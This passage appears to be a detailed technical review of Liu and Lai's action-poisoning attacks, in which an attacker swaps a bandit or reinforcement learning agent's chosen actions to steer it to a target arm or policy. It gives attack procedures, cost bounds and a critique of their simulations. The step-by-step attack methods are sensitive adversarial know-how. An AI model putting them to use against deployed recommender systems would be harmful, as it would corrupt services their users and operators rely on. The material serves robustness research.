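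The other change concerns the attacker's tests. The limit on plays of arm $j$ covers the whole run, whichever arm the learner had chosen at the time. Liu and Lai charge the full excess $b$ to each of the nine non-target arms, although the nine share it. If $M$ is the total number of non-target choices, adding the inequalities for all the arms gives

$$gM < a\sqrt{(K-1)M} + b,$$

and with $b = 87.6$ this holds only for $M$ below about 5,500. The order of growth is still $\log T$.

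The actual number of swaps is probably much lower still, because the attacker needs few tests. The proof allows up to 477 plays of arms other than the worst. If every reward equalled its mean, the attacker in this setting would make at most about 20 such plays. Arms with means of 0.5 and above would need no test after the opening rounds, because even their first lower bounds are above 0.1. The whole attack would then take roughly 1,250 to 1,300 swaps. Much of the excess over the oracle attacker's 1,160 would come from the opening rewards, which the oracle would have replaced.

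### The simulations

Liu and Lai ran the attack on UCB in this setting, with normally distributed noise, and averaged the results over 20 trials of ten million rounds each. Under the attack, UCB chose the target, the second-worst of ten arms, in nearly every round, whereas it would otherwise choose that arm only a few times per run.

They then varied the noise, with $\sigma$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the target's gap fixed at 0.1. The number of swaps increased with the noise and grew roughly logarithmically over the run, as the theorem predicts. They report these counts only as curves, on a scale that runs to about 30,000. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the upper bound from Theorem 1 is 680,000 swaps, more than twenty times the top of that scale. The simple estimate for the oracle attack at that noise level is 29,000, so not knowing the means seems to have added few swaps in the simulation.

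Another experiment shows more clearly how many swaps the search adds. Liu and Lai kept $\sigma$ equal to the target's gap and set both to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 in turn. The number of swaps the oracle attack uses depends only on the ratio of the two, so it should stay near 1,160 in all three cases. The sum of $g/g_j$ in Corollary 1, which reflects how hard it is to find the worst arm, does change. The number of swaps rose with this sum, but all the curves fit on a scale that runs to about 1,500. The search therefore added a few hundred swaps at most, whereas Theorem 1 allows totals of about 39,000, 81,000 and 110,000. The case with a gap of 0.9 is weak evidence about steering a learner, since a target with a mean of 1.0 is already at least as good as every other arm.

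Liu and Lai also ran the LCB attack in their test of the oracle attack with a limit of 2,000 swaps, and it succeeded there too. If $\sigma$ was 0.1 in that test, Theorem 1 would have guaranteed success only with about 2,800 swaps.

These results support the theory for a narrow range of cases. Every simulation used ten arms with evenly spread means and normal noise, against a learner that followed the UCB formula exactly. Liu and Lai did not test real click data or near-ties between arms, where their bound is weakest. Liu's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms*, includes this work and still gives the attack cost as order $\log T$.

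### What the attacker and the proof depend on

The target must not be the worst arm, as explained earlier. The attacker must also see every choice and every reward. Missing a reward only slows the attacker's learning, but missing a choice lets the learner record a genuine reward from a good arm. One such reward does little damage. If the attacker missed a fixed share of choices, however, the apparent means of the good arms would settle above the worst arm's mean, and with a small gap $g$ they could exceed the target's mean.

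The attacker also needs a reasonable value for $\sigma$. If it sets $\sigma$ too low, the margins are too narrow and it may settle on the wrong arm after an unlucky start, like the attacker who looks only at observed means. Setting $\sigma$ too high is safer but leads to more tests. Liu justifies assuming light-tailed noise with the example of clicks on recommended articles, which can only be 0 or 1. For sales revenue, where a few huge orders can dominate the average, the margins might not hold.

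The arms' reward distributions must also stay fixed, because the attacker averages over all its past data and may not play an arm again for a very long time after ruling it out. On a news site, a story that was popular in the morning could be the least-read by evening, but the attacker's averages would still include the morning's data. Standard UCB has the same weakness, so the learner would also be slow to notice the change.

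The proof uses the UCB formula only to show that the opening rewards and the test rewards do not keep the learner away from the target for long. Apart from those opening rewards and a number of test rewards of order $\log T$, the learner sees the same altered problem as under the oracle attack. The attacker's ledger is accurate and the limit on its tests holds against any learner, provided the attacker begins with a genuine reward from each arm. Extending the proof to another algorithm would require showing again that the opening and test rewards do not delay the learner for long.

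A learner that is slow to abandon an early favourite could be harder to attack, because the misleading rewards come mostly near the start. Liu and Lai suggest that Bayesian algorithms, which include Thompson sampling, may resist the attack better because of their additional randomness. They left this question to future work, and their conference paper also left open the case of ε-greedy, which usually chooses the arm with the highest observed mean but picks one at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. They later tested a modified attack on versions of both algorithms that use context, but those tests do not settle the question for bandits without context.

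For ε-greedy, the attack cost depends mainly on how $\varepsilon$ changes over time. If it stays at 10% and there are ten arms, random choices alone land on a non-target arm in 9% of rounds. Even an attacker that already knows the worst arm must swap these choices in 8% of rounds, so the attack cost grows in proportion to $T$. If $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, the number of random choices grows only logarithmically. Jun and colleagues proved a logarithmic attack cost for reward poisoning under that schedule, with the learner choosing the target whenever it does not explore. However, their attacker can lower a reward by any amount, whereas an attacker limited to swaps would have to get the same result from the worst arm's genuine rewards.

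## Swaps against learners that use context

The algorithms considered so far look for the one arm that is best on average. But a news site usually knows something about each visitor, and an article that most sports fans open may interest hardly anyone else. A contextual bandit algorithm uses such information. In each round, it observes a context, a list of numbers describing the situation, before choosing an arm. The reward depends on both the context and the arm.

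In *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai extended their attack to learners that use context. The journal version, *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), keeps the attack and its main results and adds tests of cases where the assumptions fail.

### Linear rewards and LinUCB

In a linear contextual bandit, each arm $i$ has an unknown vector of weights $\theta_i$. The arm's mean reward in context $x$ is the inner product $\langle x,\theta_i\rangle$, which is the sum of each number in the context times its matching weight. The observed reward is this mean plus random noise. Suppose the site describes a visitor by the context $(1, s)$, where $s$ is the share of sports stories among the visitor's past clicks. An article with weights $(0.2, 0.6)$ then gets clicks from 20% of visitors who never read about sport and 80% of those who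 read about nothing else. The benchmark for regret is now the best arm for each visitor.

LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced in their work on Yahoo's front page, is the counterpart of UCB for this problem. For each arm it fits a linear regression to the contexts and rewards recorded under that arm, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta_i$. It then chooses the arm with the highest optimistic estimate for the current context,

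$$U_i = \langle x,\hat\theta_i\rangle + \beta_i\sqrt{x^\top V_i^{-1}x}, \qquad V_i = \lambda I + \sum_{s:\,I_s=i} x_s x_s^\top.$$

The matrix $V_i$ replaces the count $N_i$. It records which kinds of context the learner has seen with arm $i$, so the margin can be narrow for sports fans and wide for everyone else. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the regression stable while data are scarce, and $\beta_i$ grows slowly with the number of choices.

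The attacker sits in the same place as before and also sees the context.

### Why the worst arm no longer suits

The oracle attack on a plain bandit plays the worst arm whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm. With contexts, the worst arm can change from one visitor to the next, so the rewards recorded under a non-target arm can come from different linear rules and may not fit any single linear rule.

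Suppose the target article gets clicks from 50% of visitors and article A from 45%, whatever the visitors' interests. Article B gets clicks from 80% of visitors with $s = 0$, falling steadily to 10% at $s = 1$. The worst article is A for visitors with $s$ below 0.5 and B for the rest. If the attacker always replaces an article with the worst one for the visitor, that article's click rate therefore appears to stay at 45% up to $s = 0.5$ and then fall steadily to 10% at $s = 1$.

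A straight line cannot follow that bend. If the learner has tried the article on visitors spread evenly over the range, its regression line runs from 0.54 at $s=0$ down to 0.19 at $s=1$. For visitors with $s$ below about 0.11, the line lies above the target's 0.50, even though the rewards recorded there average only 0.45, so the learner would keep showing them the wrong article. Those extra showings would gradually pull the line down at that end, so the attack might still succeed, but the earlier proof no longer covers it because it relied on a regret guarantee that requires linear rewards.

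### Mixing the target with the worst arm

Liu and Lai solve this by having the attacker choose at random between two replacements. The attacker still leaves the target alone. When the learner chooses any other arm, the attacker plays the target with probability $\varepsilon$ and the arm that is worst in the current context otherwise. Write $m$ for the target's mean reward in this context and $w$ for the worst arm's. The probability is

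$$\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\alpha)m-w}{m-w},$$

which makes the average reward $\varepsilon m + (1-\varepsilon)w = (1-\alpha)m$. If the target is worth 0.5, the worst arm 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, then $\varepsilon$ is $0.2/0.3 = 2/3$. The learner receives an average of $\tfrac23\times0.5+\tfrac13\times0.2 = 0.4$, which is 80% of the target's reward.

The attacker recalculates $\varepsilon$ for every context to keep the apparent reward at a fixed fraction of the target's. This restores the linear rule, since $(1-\alpha)\langle x,\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle$ is what an arm with weights $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{target}}$ would earn. In every context, each non-target arm looks like a slightly worse copy of the target. In the example with articles A and B, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.05. At that value, the attacker shows the target half the time to visitors with $s$ below 0.5 and about 94% of the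 time to those with $s=1$, and the learner sees a click rate of 47.5% for all visitors.

The attack works only if the worst arm is always far enough below the target. Liu and Lai require positive mean rewards and $w \le (1-2\alpha)m$ in every context. These conditions put $\varepsilon$ between $1/2$ and $1-\alpha$, so when the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker usually plays the target instead, which still counts as a swap.

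The regret argument from the oracle attack applies again, because each non-target choice adds at least $\alpha\gamma$ to the learner's regret, where $\gamma$ is the target's smallest mean reward in any context. Liu and Lai conclude in their preprint that any learner with sublinear regret will choose the target in almost every round. This holds only if the learner's regret guarantee tolerates extra noise. Switching between rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14, which can exceed the noise already in the rewards.

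Imitating the target also increases the number of swaps the attack needs. In the numerical example, the apparent gap is 0.1, whereas always playing the worst arm would give 0.3. Against plain UCB, where the number of swaps grows with the inverse square of the gap, the smaller gap would require about nine times as many swaps. A white-box attacker could double the gap by aiming for $(1-2\alpha)m$. The smaller gap gives an attacker who has to estimate the rewards a margin for error.

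### Estimating the weights during the attack

The black-box attacker does not know the coefficient vectors or the learner's algorithm, so it runs its own regression for each arm and uses the estimates in place of the true coefficients. When the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker picks the non-target arm with the smallest lower confidence bound in the current context, as in the attack on plain bandits. It then chooses at random between the target and that arm.

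The attacker corrects its records for the random draw by importance weighting, which divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2/3 and the nominee's true mean is 0.2. The attacker plays the nominee with probability 1/3 and multiplies the reward by three, recording 0.6 on average. Otherwise it records a zero for the nominee. The long-run average is $\tfrac13\times0.6 = 0.2$, the true mean. The attacker weights the target's rewards the same way, so it records a reward of 0.5 as 0.75 in two thirds of these rounds and records zero in the others.

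Liu and Lai use the weights because a successful attack leaves few plays of any non-target arm, and weighting lets every nomination add an entry to the nominee's record. However, the zeros contain no information about the arm's reward. A regression on only the rounds in which the attacker played the arm would also be correct on average, so the weighting seems more useful for the proof than for the attack. It also increases the variance. Since $1-\varepsilon$ can be as low as $\alpha$, a weight can be as high as $1/\alpha$, and the attacker has to widen its margins for non-target arms by that factor. For the target, the factor is at most 2.

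Early estimates can be so inaccurate that the formula for $\varepsilon$ gives an impossible probability. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and an estimate of 0.5 for the target, the formula gives −1 if the nominee's estimate is 0.45 and 2 if it is 0.6. The attacker therefore clips $\varepsilon$ to the range from $1/2$ to $1-\alpha$, where the correct value must lie if the assumptions hold. It uses 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Clipping also keeps both arms' probabilities away from zero, which prevents the weights from becoming very large.

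This attacker must still know $\alpha$ or a lower bound on it, and hence how far below the target the worst arm is in every context, before it sees any rewards. Its margins also depend on the noise level, the length of the run and limits on the size of the contexts and weights. Guessing a small $\alpha$ is safe but increases the attack cost. By Liu and Lai's bounds, halving it multiplies the white-box cost by four and the black-box cost by nearly sixteen.

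### What the attack costs against LinUCB

For LinUCB the preprint derives explicit bounds. LinUCB chooses a non-target arm $i$ only when its margin and estimation errors together exceed the gap, which is at least $\alpha\gamma$. Both are proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top V_i^{-1}x}$, with a factor $c$ that grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$. A standard result on linear regression says that the squares of these roots, summed over all the rounds in which the learner chooses arm $i$, come to at most $2d\Lambda$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the context and

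$$\Lambda = \log\!\left(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\right).$$

Adding up the inequalities for all $N_i$ choices gives $\alpha\gamma N_i \le c\sqrt{2d\Lambda N_i}$, and so $N_i \le 2d\Lambda c^2/(\alpha\gamma)^2$. One logarithm comes from $\Lambda$ and the other from $c^2$. Over all non-target arms, the white-box attack cost is at most

$$\frac{2d(K-1)}{(\alpha\gamma)^2}\,\Lambda\left(2\omega+LS\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac{2KT}{\delta}}\right)^2, \qquad \omega=\sqrt\lambda S+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\tfrac K\delta+d\Lambda},$$

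with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $L$ and $S$ limit the lengths of the contexts and the coefficient vectors. The term with $LS$ allows for the scatter from the random replacements.

The black-box bound replaces $2\omega$ with $\omega$ and multiplies the result by $\left(2+\tfrac{4d}{\alpha}\sqrt{K\Lambda}\right)^2$ to cover the attacker's own errors. This factor adds a third logarithm, so the bound on the number of swaps is of order $\log^2T$ when the attacker knows the weights and $\log^3T$ when it doesn't.

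These orders of growth don't show that the attack needs few swaps in runs of ordinary length, so any evidence of that has to come from the simulations. Liu and Lai's synthetic experiment has ten arms, six-number contexts and a million rounds, with $\alpha=0.2$, $\delta=0.1$, $\lambda=2$, $L=S=\sqrt2$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Even if $\gamma$ is 1, the most favourable value in that setting, the white-box bound is 4.7 million swaps and the black-box bound is about 4.7 trillion. Both exceed the number of rounds, so neither rules out a swap in every round. The white-box bound falls below the number of rounds after nearly six million rounds, and the black-box bound only after tens of trillions.

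### A million rounds on three data sets

Liu and Lai attacked LinUCB, LinTS (a version of Thompson sampling for linear rewards) and a contextual version of ε-greedy. Each run had ten arms and a million rounds, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They used one synthetic data set, with contexts and weights drawn at random, and two data sets of ratings by real people. From the 4.1 million joke ratings in Jester they took ten jokes and 38,432 users, and from the 25 million film ratings in MovieLens 25M they took ten films and 7,344 users.

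The table shows how many times the learner chose the target.

| Learner | Data | No attack | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Synthetic | 8,681 | 981,019 | 916,141 |
| LinUCB | Jester | 16,927 | 911,677 | 875,285 |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 13,303 | 969,119 | 887,373 |
| LinTS | Synthetic | 5,047 | 981,113 | 918,404 |
| LinTS | Jester | 18,038 | 908,488 | 862,557 |
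| LinTS | MovieLens | 9,759 | 956,821 | 825,035 |
| ε-greedy | Synthetic | 2,125 | 982,123 | 973,379 |
| ε-greedy | Jester | 5,909 | 971,651 | 939,090 |
| ε-greedy | MovieLens | 3,274 | 980,066 | 935,294 |

The attack raised every learner's share of rounds on the target from under 2% to more than 82%. In the weakest result, LinTS on MovieLens still made about 175,000 non-target choices, so the attacker made at most that many swaps. This is far below the theoretical bounds but still more than one round in six. On a plain bandit, steering UCB to the second-worst of ten arms takes little more than a thousand swaps in ten million rounds.

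The attack also worked on learners that the LinUCB theorems don't cover. Its success against ε-greedy probably depends on how little that learner explored. Without an attack, ε-greedy chose the target 2,125 times. A random choice among ten arms picks the target a tenth of the time, so random exploration took up at most about 2% of rounds.

Liu and Lai report that the attack cost grew sublinearly in every case. Their curves flatten, but a single run length isn't enough to distinguish $\log^3T$ from, say, $\sqrt T$. They also reduced the real ratings to six features per user and per item, then simulated rewards from the linear model with added normal noise. The tests therefore don't show how the attack fares when people's tastes fit a linear rule only roughly.

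### Outside the assumptions

The preprint does not give the value of $\alpha$ in these experiments. The journal version repeats the same results and gives it as 0.2, adding that the target may therefore have been the worst arm in some rounds. With $\alpha=0.2$, however, the theory requires the worst arm to earn at most 60% of what the target earns. In the synthetic data, this can have happened in only a small share of rounds. As Liu and Lai describe the random draws, the arms' mean rewards cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

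In most rounds the formula for $\varepsilon$ would then have given less than one half, and often less than zero. A program that compares a random number with a negative $\varepsilon$ plays the worst arm every time. If the paper's program did this, the white-box results come largely from the simple attack that the mixture was meant to replace. The black-box attacker, which never lets $\varepsilon$ fall below one half, would have left the other arms only about half as far below the target as the white-box attacker did. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of non-target choices, which is consistent with the results for LinUCB. It made about 19,000 such choices under the white-box attack and 84,000 under the black-box attack. On this reading, most of the difference between the two attacks comes from the clipping, and rather little from the black-box attacker not knowing the weights.

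Liu and Lai also tested the attack on synthetic data in which the target was the worst arm for a controlled share of contexts, from 0.1% to 50%. The total number of swaps rose roughly in proportion to that share. Small shares barely hindered the attack, but at the upper end of the range it required hundreds of thousands of swaps in a million rounds.

They argue that no attack can succeed with few swaps on every sequence of contexts. Suppose the target is the worst arm in every context during the first $T_0$ rounds, where $T_0$ is a fixed share of the run. The attacker then has to replace the target itself, as on a plain bandit. With $C$ such swaps, it can raise the learner's estimates for the target, averaged over the $T_0$ rounds, by at most the order of $\log T\sqrt{C/T_0}$. To give the target a fixed lead, the attacker therefore needs a number of swaps proportional to $T_0$, apart from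 logarithmic factors.

The weak point of this argument is the fixed lead, because a lead that shrinks as the run gets longer takes fewer swaps and may be enough. If the context stayed the same throughout those rounds, the learner would face a plain bandit, where the estimated number of swaps needed to promote the worst arm grows only as $T^{2/3}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For changing contexts, Liu and Lai suggest that the attacker could give up on the contexts where the target is worst, and nearby ones, and make the target look best everywhere else. They sketch this for an attacker who knows the weights and leave the analysis to future work.

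The requirement of positive rewards is easier to relax. If a target's mean reward is negative, $(1-\alpha)$ times that reward is higher, so the other arms would look better than the target. The attacker can avoid this by adding a constant to all rewards in its own calculations. Liu and Lai rescaled the synthetic rewards to lie between −1 and 1, used a constant of 3, and report that the attack still worked. But the shift makes the condition on the worst arm much stricter. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a target mean of 0, the worst arm would need a mean of −1.2, which is outside the range, so the proof again does not apply.

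The journal version extends the attack to generalized linear models, in which a fixed curve converts the weighted sum into the mean reward. Such a curve can keep predicted click rates between 0 and 1. All of these results assume that every arm has its own weights. In another common model, the arms share one weight vector and each arm has its own context. Rewards from the target then also affect the learner's estimates for the other arms, so the attacker can no longer give those arms arbitrary weights. Liu and Lai note that Wang, Xu and Wang proved in 2022 that some attack goals are impossible in linear bandits with shared weights. Liu and Lai leave open how far swaps can steer a contextual learner of this kind.

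## Swaps against reinforcement learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an action earns a reward and also affects the situation the learner faces next, so a single swap can change the rest of a game or a car journey. In contextual bandits, the learner's choice doesn't affect who visits the site next. In 2021 Liu and Lai extended their attack to reinforcement learning agents with a limited number of situations and actions.

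### States, policies and values

The learner's state is its current situation. In state $s$ it chooses an action $a$, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. After $H$ steps the episode ends and a new one starts, so $K$ episodes contain $T = KH$ steps. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. Its value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the learner starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the learner first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Regret is the total value the learner loses over all episodes by not following the best policy.

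In reinforcement learning, a swap makes the learner credit both the reward and the next state to the wrong action. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, with value $V^\dagger$ and Q-values $Q^\dagger$.

As in the bandit attacks, the attacker needs to know which action is worst, but immediate rewards don't reliably identify it here. Suppose a news site shows each visitor two pages and the attacker wants it to lead with a feature article. The second-page figures below assume the site follows the target policy on that page.

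| First article | Clicks on first page | Visitor afterwards | Clicks on second page | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.7 | interested | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Feature (target) | 0.5 | interested | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Notice | 0.3 | interested | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Clickbait | 0.6 | annoyed | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The clickbait is worse than the notice in the long run, even though more visitors click on it than on the feature. An attacker who looked only at the first page would swap in the notice instead. The worst action in a state is therefore the one with the lowest $Q^\dagger$. The attacker can assume that the learner follows the target policy afterwards because the attacker leaves target choices alone, so a learner that has adopted the target policy for the later steps earns that policy's true value there.

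The attack requires that, in every state and at every step, some action is worse than the one the target policy prescribes. Liu and Lai write this condition as $V_h^\dagger(s) > \min_a Q_h^\dagger(s,a)$ and call the smallest difference between the two sides $\Delta_{\min}$. They describe the condition as ruling out the worst policy, but it also rules out any target that prescribes the worst action in even one state, however good the target is elsewhere. If all actions are equally good in some state, no target satisfies the condition.

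### Trading places with the optimal action

A white-box attacker can work out the optimal policy by calculating backwards from the last step. It can then use what Liu and Lai call the exchange attack, playing the target action when the learner chooses the optimal one, and vice versa. It leaves all other choices alone.

To the learner, the two actions have exchanged names. The target policy looks optimal, and if the original optimum is unique, any learner with sublinear regret will come to choose the target in almost every step. This works even for the worst policy, because the attack only relabels actions and doesn't have to make anything look worse than it is.

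However, the attacker has to swap every target choice that differs from the optimal action, so the attack cost can reach the order of $T$. The victim also loses almost nothing while the attack runs. The news site learns to choose the feature, but its visitors see the quiz. The attack would do harm later if the operator froze the learned policy and the attacker withdrew, because visitors would then see the feature.

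### The α-portion attack

To reduce the cost, the second white-box attack never touches target choices. When the learner chooses any other action, the attacker plays the worst action with probability $\alpha$ and the target action otherwise. A non-target action then appears to be worth

$$(1-\alpha)V_h^\dagger(s) + \alpha\min_a Q_h^\dagger(s,a),$$

which is below $V_h^\dagger(s)$ by $\alpha$ times the gap in that state. On the news site, the quiz appears to be worth 0.7 if $\alpha = 1$ and 0.85 if $\alpha = 1/2$, compared with 1.0 for the feature.

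Liu and Lai prove by working backwards from the last step that the target policy is optimal in this altered environment. At the last step there are no future rewards, so each non-target action looks worse than the target action on immediate reward alone. Now suppose the target policy looks best from step $h+1$ onwards. The most the learner can then expect from those steps is the target policy's true value, so a non-target action at step $h$ is worth the mixture above, which is again less than the target action's value.

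As with the oracle attack, the learner's own regret guarantee limits the cost. The value a learner loses in an episode is the expected sum of the gaps at the steps where it departs from the best policy. Under the attack, each departure adds at least $\alpha\Delta_{\min}$. If $\mathcal R(T)$ is an upper bound on the learner's expected regret, then

$$\mathbb E[\text{swaps}] \le \mathbb E[\text{non-target choices}] \le \frac{\mathcal R(T)}{\alpha\Delta_{\min}}.$$

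A version that holds with probability $1-p$ replaces $\mathcal R(T)$ with the larger $\mathcal R_p = \mathcal R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{\mathcal R(T)\log(1/p)}$. An ordinary regret guarantee is enough because the mixture of actions stays the same throughout the run, so the learner faces one fixed environment.

A white-box attacker should set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives the widest gap. With one state and one-step episodes, this is the oracle attack on a plain bandit. The contextual attack had to mix in the target so that the rewards still followed a linear rule. That constraint doesn't apply here, because the learners keep a separate estimate for every state, step and action. The mixture becomes useful when the attacker has to estimate the Q-values.

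### LCB-H step by step

LCB-H is the black-box version. For every combination of step, state and action, the attacker keeps three numbers: a count $N$ of how often the environment received the action, an estimate $\hat Q$ of its Q-value under the target policy, and a lower confidence bound $L$. At the start, $N$ and $\hat Q$ are zero and $L$ is minus infinity, so the attacker prioritizes actions it has never tried.

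Each episode then runs as follows.

1. The attacker records the first state and waits for the learner's choice.
2. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker lets it through and gives the step a weight of 1.
3. If the learner chooses another action, the attacker draws a random number. With probability $1/H$ it plays the non-target action with the smallest $L$ in this state and gives the step a weight of 0. Otherwise it plays the target action, with a weight of $H/(H-1)$.
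4. The environment returns a reward and a new state, which the attacker adds to its record. It repeats this until the episode ends.
5. The attacker goes back through the record from the last step to the first. For each step it adds 1 to the count $N$ of the action that the environment received, and it updates that action's $\hat Q$ with the reward plus the weighted sum of all later rewards. The weight on the later rewards is the product of the weights of the later steps.
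6. It sets the lower bound to
$$L = \hat Q - \bigl(e(H-h)+1\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N}},$$
where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $p$ is the chance of error it accepts.

An invented episode with $H = 4$ shows the backward pass. When the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker plays the action it guesses is worst a quarter of the time and the target action otherwise. The weight for playing the target in this case is $4/3$.

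| Step | Learner chooses | Attacker plays | Weight | Reward | Entry in the average for the played action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | target | target | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 × 2 = 1 |
| 2 | other | guessed worst | 0 | 0 | 0 + 4/3 × 2 = 2.67 |
| 3 | other | target | 4/3 | 1 | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| 4 | target | target | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entry for step 2 estimates what the guessed worst action leads to if the target policy takes over afterwards. The later rewards add up to 2, but the attacker enters them as 2.67 to compensate for episodes in which it would have departed from the target policy at step 3 and entered zero. At step 1 the attacker has to enter zero for the later rewards, because those after step 2 no longer reflect what the target policy would have earned. As in the contextual attack, these importance weights make the estimates correct on average.

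With $H = 1$ the attacker would always play its guess, and LCB-H becomes almost the same as the attack on plain bandits.

### Why the attacker plays its guess so rarely

If the attacker always played the suspected worst action, it would widen the gap as much as possible but learn too little about the target policy. To estimate the Q-value of an action at the first step, it needs episodes in which the environment receives target actions at every later step. The learner seldom chooses those actions early in the run, so the attacker has to supply them.

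Suppose an episode has ten steps and the learner never chooses the target. If the attacker plays its guess one time in ten, the nine steps after the first all follow the target policy with probability $0.9^9$, or about 39%, and the largest possible weight is $(10/9)^9 \approx 2.6$. If the attacker played its guess half the time, only one episode in 512 would be usable, with a weight of 512. The average would still be correct in the long run, but most of its entries would be zero and a few would be very large. With a share of $1/H$, the weight stays below $e \approx 2.72$ however long the episode is, and this bound is the source of the $e$ in the formula for $L$.

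The first steps of an episode are much harder for the attacker to judge than the last. With ten states, five actions, ten billion steps and $p = 0.05$, reducing the margin to 0.3 takes about 680 plays of an action at step 10 and about 440,000 at step 1. Step 1 takes more plays because the attacker must allow for nine further rewards, each multiplied by as much as $e$.

### What the theorems guarantee

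Theorem 2 of Liu and Lai bounds both the number of swaps and the number of non-target choices. With probability at least $1-4p$, neither exceeds

$$\frac{H}{\Delta_{\min}}\,\mathcal R_p+307\,SA\,\frac{H^4}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\log\frac{2SAT}{p},$$

where $\mathcal R_p$ has the same meaning as above. The first term is the α-portion bound with $\alpha = 1/H$. The second is the price of searching for the worst actions. Its fourth power of $H$ comes from two sources. If the learner makes $M$ non-target choices, the attacker plays its guess in about $M/H$ of them, so the learner's accumulated loss is about $M\Delta_{\min}/H$ minus whatever the attacker gives away through wrong guesses. Those errors are at most twice the margin, which is itself proportional to $H$, and over the whole run they add up to at most the order of $H\sqrt{SAM\log T}$. Setting $M\Delta_{\min}/H$ equal to this amount and solving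 for $M$ gives $SAH^4\log T/\Delta_{\min}^2$.

Here $\mathcal R(T)$ has to bound the learner's dynamic regret, because the attacker revises its estimate of the worst action as it collects data, and this changes the learner's environment between episodes. Dynamic regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode, which is a harder standard than one fixed best policy. Most textbook guarantees cover only a fixed environment, and Liu and Lai list this requirement among the limitations of their work. Their proof seems to need only a weaker assumption, since its first line compares the learner with the target policy alone, and dynamic regret is used only as an upper bound on that comparison.

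They avoid the assumption for one particular learner, UCB-H, a form of Q-learning with optimistic estimates. UCB-H keeps an estimate for every state, step and action, and always chooses the action with the highest. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state, and adds a bonus that plays the part of UCB's margin. Theorem 3 states that LCB-H steers UCB-H to any permitted target policy with a number of swaps of order

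$$H^5\log\frac{2H}{p}+\frac{SAH^4}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{H^{10}SA\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}.$$

This grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but as the tenth power of the episode length $H$. Liu and Lai cite a known regret bound for UCB-H in a fixed environment, which would reduce the power to 7 if it also held for dynamic regret. They attribute the difference to the changing environment.

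### A billion episodes

The main simulation has ten states arranged in a ring. The learner can stay where it is or move one or two states in either direction. A move succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 1 that depends on the state and action. If it fails, the learner lands at random on one of the five nearest states, including its current one. Rewards are 0 or 1, with means drawn from 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Liu and Lai picked the target policy at random after excluding the worst action. Each run had a billion episodes of ten steps and took about twenty hours on one processor core.

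Liu and Lai attacked UCB-H and two other learners. UCB-B is a variant of UCB-H that adjusts its bonus to the observed variance, and UCBVI-CH builds a model of the environment and plans with it. Against all three, the number of swaps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the LCB-H attack needed almost as few swaps as the white-box attack. They show these results only as curves.

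The theorems would not have guaranteed this outcome. At the last step of an episode the gap is simply a difference between two mean rewards, so $\Delta_{\min}$ is at most $0.8-0.2=0.6$. With $p=0.05$, the second term of Theorem 2 alone then comes to

$$\frac{307\times10\times5\times10^4\times30.6}{0.6^2}\approx1.3\times10^{10}.$$

The run had only $10^{10}$ steps, so the bound does not rule out a swap at every step. If the target action beats the worst by only one reward level in some state, which is more realistic, $\Delta_{\min}$ is at most 0.15 and the term rises to about 210 billion. Even with the larger gap, the bound in Theorem 3 is more than 40 trillion, without counting its unstated constant. The evidence that LCB-H works at this scale therefore comes from the simulation.

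The comparison with the white-box attack also makes LCB-H look better than it is. The white-box attacker in the simulation used $\alpha = 1/H$, as LCB-H does to collect data, although an attacker who knows the environment has no reason to limit itself this way. For a learner whose regret grows with the inverse of the smallest gap, as in the bound for UCB-H, the bound on the attack cost grows with the inverse square of $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 instead of 0.1 would lower that bound by a factor of 100. The curves show that searching for the worst action adds little to the attack cost, but they don't show how much playing that action so rarely adds.

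A second simulation uses a four-by-four grid with four blocked cells. The learner earns 1 for reaching a special jump, 1 at the final cell, and less for ordinary moves. The target policy heads for the final cell but avoids the jump. Liu and Lai again report logarithmic growth against the same three learners. But the grid as they describe it breaks their own condition. Every action in the final cell earns 1 and returns the learner to the start, so no action there is worse than the target. The learner would have no reason to prefer the target action in that cell, and its non-target choices would grow in proportion to the number of visits. Since the reported curves are logarithmic, the program probably did not count choices made there. In practice an attacker could ignore such states, because the learner's action in them changes neither its reward nor its next state.

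### Deep learners

In the ring simulation, the attacker had to keep 500 estimates, one for each combination of ten steps, ten states and five actions. A learner that plays a video game from screen images encounters far too many states for the attacker to keep a separate estimate for each combination. Liu and Lai expect their idea to extend to learners that generalise between states, but their proofs do not cover such learners.

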